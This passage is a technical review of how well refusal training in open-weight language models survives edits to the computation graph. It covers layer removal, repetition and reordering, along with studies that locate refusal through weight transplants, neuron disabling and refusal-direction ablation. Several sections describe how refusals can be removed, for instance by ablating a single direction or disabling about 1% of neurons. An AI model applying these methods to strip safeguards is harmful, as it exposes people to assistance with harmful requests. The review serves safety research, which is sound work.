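# Tamper resistance against edits to a model's computation graph

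## What a computation graph is and who can edit it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing such a model, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard of this kind survives deliberate modification of the model, and researchers usually measure it by the resources needed to remove the safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) observes that work on evaluating tamper resistance has dealt mainly with fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

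A model's computation graph is the list of operations it performs and the connections that determine which output feeds which input. A graph edit changes those operations or connections. Someone who holds the weights can make such an edit without changing any weights, by skipping a part of the model, running it twice, or connecting it to a different part.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward part, which treats each token on its own. Both parts compute a vector and add it to the one that came in. The running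 vector for each token is the residual stream. If h is its state before a layer and F(h) is what the layer computes, the state afterwards is

h' = h + F(h)

*LLaMA Pro* (2024), which presents a method for enlarging Meta's Llama models, spells out a layer in two steps:

x' = x + Attention(Norm(x))
y = x' + FeedForward(Norm(x'))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model rescales the state again and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, and the software uses them to pick the next token. The software then adds that token to the text and starts another pass.

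Every layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the final state is the starting vector plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. The residual stream is also the only channel between layers, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) bases its analysis on this point. A layer therefore has no separate record of which layers ran before it. It adds to whatever vector it receives, even if that vector comes from an unexpected place.

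### The weights and the graph that uses them

The weights are the numbers inside F. A separate configuration file and the program that reads it determine the order in which the layers run. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites the released configuration of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from July 2026, which lists 93 layers, 69 with one type of attention and 24 with another. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine uses files like these and can change them.

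Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) give a notation for the separation in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They freeze the weights and describe a run of the model as a list of layer numbers. For a model with D layers, the ordinary pass is the list 0, 1, …, D−1, and any other list is a different program over the same weights. They write that layer order is "fixed only by training, not by necessity".

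The plain addition h + F(h) is standard but not universal. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams, X, and updates them as X' = BX + C·F(AX), where A, B and C are learned. A blends the streams before each layer, B mixes them, and C adds the layer's output back to them. Kimi K3 replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting over earlier outputs, a design that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes. In models like these, "removing a layer" is ambiguous. An editor of DeepSeek-V4 could drop only the term containing F or also drop the mixing matrix B, and each choice would produce a different model.

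### Five kinds of edit, and a worked example

Removing a layer means passing the state straight from the layer before it to the layer after it. Repeating a layer, or a block of neighbouring layers, means running it again on its own output. Reordering means running the same layers in a different sequence, and inserting means adding an operation that the original graph did not contain. Reconnecting means changing which output feeds which input. For example, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, gave a group of middle layers the same input, ran them in parallel and passed the average of their outputs to the layers above.

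A toy network shows what the first three do. Its residual stream holds two numbers, (a, b), which start at (4, 0). Layer 1 adds half of a to b, layer 2 adds b to a, and layer 3 adds a to b.

| Edit | Layers run | State after each layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | (4, 2), (6, 2), (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| Remove layer 2 | 1, 3 | (4, 2), (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Repeat layer 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | (4, 2), (6, 2), (8, 2), (8, 10) | (8, 10) |
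| Swap layers 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | (4, 2), (4, 6), (10, 6) | (10, 6) |

All four runs use the same three rules. Removing layer 2 lowers both a and b by 2 in the output, because layer 2 would have added 2 to a and layer 3 would then have carried that 2 over into b. Everything else still reaches the output because the h in h + F(h) bypasses the missing layer unchanged. This route around the layer is called the identity path, or skip connection.

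Without the identity path, each layer's result replaces the state. In the normal order, the state becomes (0, 2), then (2, 0), then (0, 2). Removing layer 2 erases the signal, because layer 3 then receives (0, 2), copies the zero, and outputs (0, 0).

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the difference by counting paths. The signal can go through each layer or skip it, so three layers give eight paths from input to output, and n layers give 2ⁿ. Deleting one layer removes half of them. In the toy network, the four remaining paths together contribute (4, 6) of the original (6, 8). Veit and colleagues tested the idea on trained image classifiers. Deleting single blocks from a 110-layer residual network barely changed its performance, apart from a modest drop at the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any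 one layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its performance to chance.

The path count explains why a model can survive losing a layer, but it is a poor guide to how much a given layer matters. Real layers are not linear, so their paths do not add up as neatly as the toy's, and later layers depend on what earlier ones have written. With layer 1 gone, layer 2 reads a zero and contributes nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar asymmetry from the same experiment on a language model, where deleting the first layer did serious damage but deleting any other single layer had an almost imperceptible effect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy with no further training.

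A model can lose one particular behaviour while its general accuracy stays high. Suppose the toy network declines a request whenever its first number, a, ends above 5. The intact network ends with a at 6 and declines, and it still declines after the repeat and the swap. With layer 2 missing, a ends at 4 and the network answers, even though most of its state is preserved.

### Where the line between weights and graph blurs

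Removing a layer is exactly equivalent to a weight edit. The attention part and the feed-forward part each end in an output matrix. If both matrices contain only zeros, both parts add nothing and the layer returns its input unchanged, as the equations in *LLaMA Pro* show. Reordering layers is often equivalent to a weight edit too. In a standard transformer all layers have the same shape, so running layer 3 before layer 2 gives the same result as keeping the order and swapping the two layers' weights. In Kimi K3, which has two types of attention, this works only between layers of the same type. Repeating a layer is equivalent to using a deeper model that stores that layer's weights twice.

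Insertion, by contrast, can add new parameters. *LLaMA Pro* started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and inserted eight new layers among its 32, which brought it to 8.3 billion parameters. The new layers were copies of existing ones with their output matrices set to zero, so the larger model initially produced exactly the same outputs as the original. An edit that leaves every output the same is called function-preserving, and *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) proves that a layer inserted this way at any depth is function-preserving. *LLaMA Pro* then froze the original layers and trained the eight new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics, which gave the model new skills.

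The boundary between weight edits and graph edits is partly a matter of convention, but it matters in practice. Zeroing two whole matrices is formally a change of weights, but it is very different from the small, spread-out adjustments of a short round of fine-tuning, so we can't assume that a defence trained against fine-tuning covers it. A check that the original weights are intact would also not detect a changed execution order or trained layers inserted between the original ones.

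### What the holder of the weights controls

Developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, rarely rely on one safeguard. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, with protections in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Refusal training, which belongs to the first stage, further trains the model on examples of harmful requests being refused, until it is likely to refuse such requests. The learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, whereas a filter is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs.

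Once the weights are public, the filter runs only if the person operating the model chooses to run it, and Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable. The developer also cannot watch for misuse or close an account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. But even safety training depends on the graph, because the developer trained the refusals into a model that ran its layers in a certain way, and anyone who downloads the model can run them differently.

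The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It does not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

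People can also share modified copies of a model, so the skill an edit requires is a weaker barrier than it appears. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort downstream actors into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. They are mainly concerned with how the tiers interact, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

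### Editing to save money and editing to remove a safeguard

Most people who alter a graph probably serve a model to customers and want it to run faster or more cheaply, and have no interest in refusals. Some use adaptive computation, in which different tokens pass through different layers. *SafeDepth* (2026) points out that this changes every token's execution path after safety training, and in its tests the change altered which requests the models refused. Others reduce the number of loops in looped models, which apply one block of weights several times. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario with no attacker, in which an operator lowers the loop count to meet a cost target, checks the quality of the answers, and does not repeat the safety tests.

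An attacker chooses an edit to remove the model's refusals. The hardest case for a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and inspects the defended model before choosing an edit. A deployer tries a few settings and keeps one that does well on ordinary tasks, so measurements at typical settings are good evidence about the risk from deployers. They are much weaker evidence about the risk from attackers, who have many edits to choose from and need only one that works. A model with 32 layers has 2³², or more than four billion, subsets of layers that someone could run, without counting repeats or changes of order. Most of these subsets surely ruin the model, but a defence that holds for most of them may still fail.

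Attackers also have tools other than graph edits. Casper and colleagues note that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Graph edits therefore help an attacker most when a defence has made fine-tuning expensive or when the attacker has no training data. Whether or not those conditions hold, a deployer who would never knowingly remove a safeguard can still do so by accident when editing the graph.

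### Measuring refusal

Azizi and colleagues use two quantities that suit both cases. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones:

refusal gap = P(refuse | harmful) − P(refuse | harmless)

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that receive real, on-topic help. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, refused 0.887 of harmful prompts and 0.150 of harmless ones, a gap of 0.737. Its harmful compliance was 0.079. The harmful refusal rate and harmful compliance need not add up to one, because an answer can be unhelpful without being a refusal.

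A model that refuses all 260 harmful and all 200 harmless prompts in the test set has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that refuses nothing also has a gap of zero, because 0 − 0 = 0. The gap measures whether a model tells harmful and harmless requests apart, and neither model does. Their harmful compliance can differ, since it is zero for the first model and can be very high for the second.

Something close to the first case happened in practice. After one form of safety training, Ouro-1.4B running a single loop refused 0.991 of harmful prompts and 0.926 of harmless ones, a gap of only 0.066. A model that refuses nine in ten harmless requests is of little use, even though its harmful compliance of 0.009 would look excellent on its own.

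Both measures can also be wrong when an edit badly damages a model. The model may write text that stays on topic and never refuses but contains nothing useful, and an automatic judge can mistake this text for harmful help. Azizi and colleagues discard answers that repeat themselves too much before computing either rate, and report how many remain. At the most severe settings, a small fraction may remain, and the rates then describe only the prompts on which the model could still form a sentence.

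## Experiments that locate refusal within the layers

The easiest graph edits change only a few layers. It seems that such an edit can remove refusal and leave the model useful only if refusal depends on a small part of the network. Several groups have looked for that part. Some copied pieces of a safety-trained model into another model, some disabled pieces, and others examined the states that pass between layers. The groups disagree about where refusal is, partly because these methods test different things.

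### Copying weights into a less safe model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, worked with pairs of models that share an architecture. In each pair, the donor had received safety training and the recipient was less safe. The researchers copied selected weight matrices from the donor to the recipient and counted how many harmful requests the resulting model refused.

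In the Qwen pair, the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, a 28-layer model trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the Llama pair, the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers. The paper describes the Llama donor as a fine-tune of the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, so safety training may not be the only difference between the two models.

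The test prompts came from three public collections, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The researchers kept only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered, up to 30 per collection. A hybrid with nothing copied should therefore refuse about 0 prompts per collection, and one with everything copied about 30. The table gives refusals out of 30 for each collection, in that order. A block here means the feed-forward parts of four neighbouring layers.

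| Weights copied from the donor | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward parts | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention parts | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers, both parts | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers, both parts | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Strongest single block | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

Feed-forward parts carried over more refusal than attention parts in all six comparisons, the study's most solid result. In a follow-up on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful prompts, the feed-forward hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid 8. However, feed-forward parts hold several times as many weights in these models, so the difference may partly reflect how many weights the researchers copied. The feed-forward hybrid also became overcautious, refusing 33 of 100 harmless prompts, against 2 for the attention hybrid.

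The results for the two pairs are much less consistent on depth. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusal came with the first half of the layers, while in the Qwen pair the second half did at least as well as the first. Among single blocks, one a little before the middle of the stack scored highest or tied for highest in every case, and a search that added blocks one at a time selected it first in all six runs. But in two of those runs it was tied on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. In the Llama pair, only four of the 720 answers from the eight single blocks across the three collections were refusals, so the evidence that the two families agree is weak.

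Estimates from 30 prompts are also imprecise. Ten refusals out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 51%, and the next best result on that collection was nine. With 100 prompts, the best block in the Qwen pair produced 13 refusals and the next best 11. In the same test, copying five whole layers from the start, the middle or the end of the stack restored 8 refusals each time, which is hard to reconcile with refusal being strongly concentrated in the middle. Zong and colleagues did not repeat the larger test on the Llama pair. They also point out that the test used the same kind of filtered prompts, so it provides little evidence about harmful requests in general.

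### Sufficient when transplanted, necessary when removed

Transplanting a part into a model that lacks refusal tests whether that part is sufficient to introduce it, but not whether the original model can still refuse after a graph edit removes the part.

Suppose a model has eight blocks, and each adds 1 to a refusal score. If the model refuses when the score is at least 1, transplanting any single block produces refusals, but an editor would have to remove all eight to stop them. If the model refuses only when the score is at least 7, transplanting one block has no effect, but removing any two stops refusals. A study that transplanted single blocks would therefore locate refusal in every block of the first model and in none of the second, even though removing refusal from the second takes a much smaller edit.

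The Llama pair looks more like the second model. On TwinPrompt, its blocks restored 3 refusals when copied one at a time and 21 when copied together. In the Qwen pair, the one-at-a-time counts add up to 25, more than the 19 that all the blocks restored together. So the near-zero effects of single blocks in the Llama pair are not evidence that its refusals would survive losing a block. More generally, a small edit can remove even refusal that is spread across the whole network, if the network has little redundancy. Copying blocks from the recipient into the donor would test this directly, but Zong and colleagues did not try it. They recommend encoding safety more redundantly, which is also the aim of training a model to refuse with parts missing.

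Transplant experiments also fail to identify layers that work the same way in the donor and the recipient. If both models recognise a dangerous request in the same way, copying the layers responsible does not change the recipient's behaviour, even though the donor could not refuse without them.

### Disabling layers and neurons

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted runs of neighbouring layers from four models and recorded which layers were missing when refusals of 100 harmful prompts turned into harmful answers. The missing layers were mostly early and rarely late. They then built a defence, layer-specific editing, which adjusts the early layers and a few others so that the late layers' states decode to refusals even when a prompt is adversarial.

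The tally is a rough guide because it counts every layer in a deleted run, including any that played no role. Early layers also process the input for later ones, so deleting them may leave a model unable to interpret the request at all. Later work has placed the important layers deeper, but the findings could both hold if early layers detect harm in the donor and recipient models alike. Deleting those layers would then break refusal, while transplanting them would add nothing.

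Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, studied much smaller parts of the model, its individual neurons. They hypothesize that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give it a few standard ways to refuse. A small number of neurons might be enough for that. They scored neurons by their importance for safety prompts and for ordinary tasks, then disabled those that mattered almost only for safety.

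In Llama-2-7B-Chat, disabling a specific 1.3% of the units raised the average success rate of attacks from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, disabling 1.4% of the units raised attack success from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. As a comparison, the researchers disabled 14.8% of the Llama 2 model's units, chosen because they seemed redundant. Attack success reached only 14.6%, so general damage cannot explain the effect.

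This is good evidence that some neurons are necessary for refusal, but whole-layer edits are much coarser. The safety neurons may be scattered across the layers, and Li and Kim count about 70% of the units in the Llama 2 model as serving both safety and usefulness.

Li and Kim also froze the safety neurons and the most important shared neurons while fine-tuning the rest. On one dataset, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 18.8%, while fine-tuning with those neurons frozen raised it to 10.6%. Other researchers have reported that freezing does not stop fine-tuning attacks.

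Later work supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) attributes a large share of alignment to superficial knowledge, but finds that reasoning and the use of context also matter. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space that serve safety alone. They took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed five Llama and Qwen models, and kept only the part of later fine-tuning that lay along them. Those directions strengthened both useful and harmful training.

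Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether methods for finding "safety regions" pick out the same units (weights or neurons) when the harmful prompts change. They ran three methods on ten sets of prompts each. For each method, they divided the number of units found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell to 0.37 or less once they excluded units that ordinary tasks also use. Independent random choices would almost never agree across ten sets, so the methods do detect something, but the units they find vary with the prompts.

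One of those methods comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of parameters and lie mostly in the attention parts. This seems to conflict with the transplant study. Both results could be right if refusal needs attention parts that donor and recipient share, while safety training changes mostly the feed-forward parts.

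### Probes and the "safety layers"

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's state at some layer and predicts a label, such as whether the request is harmful. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and compares it with a threshold. If a probe predicts the label accurately on new prompts, the state contains information about that label, but later layers may not use it.

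*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) first compares the states that different questions produce at each layer. In the early layers, the states for a harmless and a harmful question are as similar as those for two harmless questions. A gap between the two similarities opens in a band of middle layers and then levels off. To find the limits of the band, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and counted refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

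Li and colleagues repeated both steps on four models. The gap reappeared with nine new sets of harmful questions, but the limits of the band moved when the questions changed, and in Llama 2 the new questions produced several peaks instead of one. The original code for judging refusals was not available, so the replacement judge could account for part of the mismatch, although it agreed closely with a human. The results still support the finding that models begin to represent harmful and harmless requests differently in the middle layers. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) shows a similar pattern in another model, with little separation in shallow layers and almost complete separation in middle-to-deep ones.

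### The refusal direction

Researchers can go beyond a probe by changing the state and watching what the model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the difference between two averages:

r = mean state on harmful prompts − mean state on harmless prompts

This vector is the refusal direction. To ablate it, the researchers subtract from each state h the component that lies along it:

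h' = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. If the state is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). Ablation throughout the network effectively disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding r to the states made models refuse harmless instructions. The paper therefore calls the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Many layers can write along that direction because they all share the residual stream, so the result does not place refusal in a few layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced what writes the refusal decision in Ai2's open model OLMo-3-7B. Feed-forward parts contributed 38%, and the rest came from attention heads, the units that make up an attention part. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Ablating the direction cancels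 all these contributions at once, while removing a layer cancels only that layer's share and also disables everything else the layer does.

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal also needs qualifying. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety requests. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work is described in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each mediate refusal.

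Different kinds of refusal can also depend on layers at different depths. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the component tied to harmful content had almost no effect at an early layer but a clear effect from the middle layers onwards. The other component, tied to questions about the model itself, already mattered at an early layer. Ablating the harmful-content component in late layers also changed the model's wording from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that a request is dangerous. A count based on standard refusal phrases could miss these warnings.

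These experiments need controls because any large enough disturbance may change a model's answers. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly the first output token leans toward refusal, using held-out sets of 238 and 584 harmful audio clips. In one model, ablating the refusal direction at a middle layer shifted this measure by about 7, while ablating random directions shifted it by at most 0.02. The transplant study has no comparable control, such as copying an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

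### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two points in the prompt. The states at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. The states at the last token of the prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, grouped by whether the model would refuse.

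The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though the same push makes models refuse ordinary requests. In the discussion under the researchers' post about the work, a reader objected that answering "no" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

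Reblitz-Richardson reproduced the change of answer in only one of two models. Pushing Qwen2.5-14B along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of its replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the strength of the push and included random directions. The separation between judging and refusing also varies between models. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 cut the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing refusal lowered judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60.

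A graph edit could therefore stop refusals by destroying the representation of harm, or by leaving it intact and breaking its link to refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains that refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, which call for opposite remedies: more or better safety data in the first, and repairing the link in the second. Probes can help tell them apart, including in looped models that run fewer loops, but a probe trained on one kind of input may fail on another. The study tried to settle the question with a transferred probe but withdrew the result.

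## Removing, repeating and reordering layers in ordinary transformers

Researchers who compress models have studied removing whole layers in detail, mostly in dense models (ordinary transformers in which every layer has its own weights and runs once). Few of them measured refusal, but their results on capability still matter for safety because refusal rates mean little for a model too damaged to write a coherent answer.

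### How compression methods choose layers

Depth pruning means removing whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. Most methods look for layers that seem redundant. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a widely used score, Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to

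BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the state entering the layer, y is the state leaving it, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The average runs over the tokens in a sample of text. The fraction is the cosine similarity of x and y, so a layer that leaves the direction of x unchanged scores 0. The method removes the layers with the lowest scores.

In the toy network from the first section, layer 1 turns (4, 0) into (4, 2) and has a Block Influence score of 0.11. Layer 2 turns (4, 2) into (6, 2) and scores 0.01, and layer 3 turns (6, 2) into (6, 8) and scores 0.18. Pruning by Block Influence would therefore remove layer 2, which the toy network needs to refuse. The score measures the size of a layer's change but not its purpose, so a layer that looks redundant can still determine whether the model refuses a request.

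*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removes a single run of consecutive layers, chosen by the angle between the hidden states before and after it. *LaCo* (2024) merges later layers into earlier ones instead of discarding them. The simplest rule is to remove layers from the end of the stack. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.371 on eight benchmarks when pruned this way, compared with 0.304 when the layers were chosen at random.

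Layers that produce similar states are not always safe to remove. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing layers to remove from Qwen3-8B: picking layers whose states are similar, and swapping pairs of layers to find swaps that barely change the model's output. Removing one layer raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 9.6% when the layer was chosen by similarity and by 2.5% when it was chosen by the swap test. For three layers, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%.

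### What removal costs

In early work, *ShortGPT* reported that a model could keep about 90% of its performance with about 25% fewer parameters. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* found that removing up to about half of the layers caused little loss on question-answering benchmarks. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on each other, so removing one of these layers has little effect on its neighbours.

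Later studies found that the damage from removing layers depends heavily on how the model is tested. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same multiple-choice benchmark in three ways. Two of the methods compare the probabilities the model assigns to supplied text, and with these, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. The third method has the model write its answer, and with it, removing middle or deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

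Written answers are a harder test partly because errors accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it writes 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. But removing layers can also cause errors on the first token, before any can accumulate. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caused large drops in accuracy. Removing certain layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct made it fail to balance brackets when writing code. Summarisation remained mostly stable.

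Further training repairs some of this damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones. A pruned Llama model recovered to about 90% of its original score on classification benchmarks but only 63.4% on tasks that require written answers. Even when they trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Llama model reached only 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3%, against 46.1%. These experiments used a single graphics processor, so a developer with much more computing power might do better. The researchers also examined a public model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still had trouble with simple arithmetic, but they treat that result as suggestive because the model differed from theirs in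 several other ways.

Smaller models seem to tolerate even less. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used Block Influence to prune between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. None of the four kept more than 7% of its maths score or 5% of its score for calling software functions. After losing only one of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 75% of its score on every ability tested except maths, where it kept 35%.

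The early findings therefore hold for the tests used, but a pruned model that does well on multiple-choice questions may be unable to complete a task with several steps. This applies to harmful tasks too, so the number of harmful requests a pruned model answers is a poor measure of how much useful help it gives.

### Running layers again or in a different order

Sun and colleagues compared several edits to the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, without retraining. They scaled each benchmark score from 0 (guessing) to 1 (the intact model) and took the median. The least harmful edits were running the middle layers in random order and running them in parallel three times, feeding their average output back in each time. Reversing their order was somewhat worse, running them in parallel once was worse still, and skipping them was even worse. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre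 one was by far the most harmful, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing.

This ranking suggests that having all the layers present matters more than having them in the right order. It does not show that repetition is always the worst edit, because replacing the middle layers with copies also removes the original layers. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated additions push the residual stream away from the states later layers normally receive. They also ran layers two or three times, and the model still scored below the intact one.

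Maths performance again fell the most. In one example, a model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but then calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

Garcia compared swapping two layers with overwriting one of them with a copy of the other. He measured how far each edit moved the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. In every model and pair he tested, swapping disturbed the output no more than overwriting did. This fits the finding that losing a layer's contribution is worse than moving it. The disturbance varied greatly between models, so a result about layer order in one model is weak evidence about another. In GPT-2 Medium, overwriting gave a divergence below 0.10 for all but the bottom one of the 23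 pairs of neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, the average for neighbouring layers was 1.13.

More recent work reports that repeating layers can improve a model. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites experiments in which running a well-chosen block of layers twice raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5–16%, with no training. The position of the useful block differs between models and follows no known pattern in their depth, width or training data. Each layer changes the model's state, and *CircuitProbe* locates the block by measuring how quickly the size of these changes levels off from layer to layer, which doesn't require running benchmarks. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also repeated some layers of frozen models and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, since a search can find the few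 blocks that benefit from a second run. But reporting the best of many blocks tried on a benchmark exaggerates the gain, unless the researchers confirm it on questions they did not use in the search.

Developers also repeat layers to build larger models, a method called depth up-scaling. *XMainframe* (2024), which presents a coding model for old mainframe software, explains the steps. The developer copies a model with n layers, removes the last m layers from the original and the first m from the copy, and places the copy on top. The new model has

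s = 2(n − m)

layers. *XMainframe* started with a 30-layer model and used m = 6, which gave 48 layers. The first six and last six layers of the original appear once in the new model and the other 18 appear twice. Its size grew from 7 billion to 10.5 billion parameters.

Before further training, this model computes what the original would if it ran its 18 middle layers twice. Up-scaled models initially perform worse than the originals, so developers train them further, which allows the two copies of each layer to diverge. After that training, *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) outperformed Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on standard language tasks. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) uses SOLAR's method as a baseline for expanding Llama-3.1-8B from 32 layers to 48. These results show that a model can learn to use repeated layers, but they are little evidence of how a model performs when it repeats layers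 without training.

No one seems to have directly tested whether a safety-trained dense model still refuses harmful requests after someone repeats or reorders its layers. The capability results can't answer this question, because benchmark scores and average divergences mostly reflect ordinary text. An edit could leave them almost unchanged while altering how the model responds to the few prompts it should refuse. A safety test of a finished up-scaled model wouldn't answer it either, because the model's behaviour also depends on the training that followed the edit.

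### Refusal after removing layers

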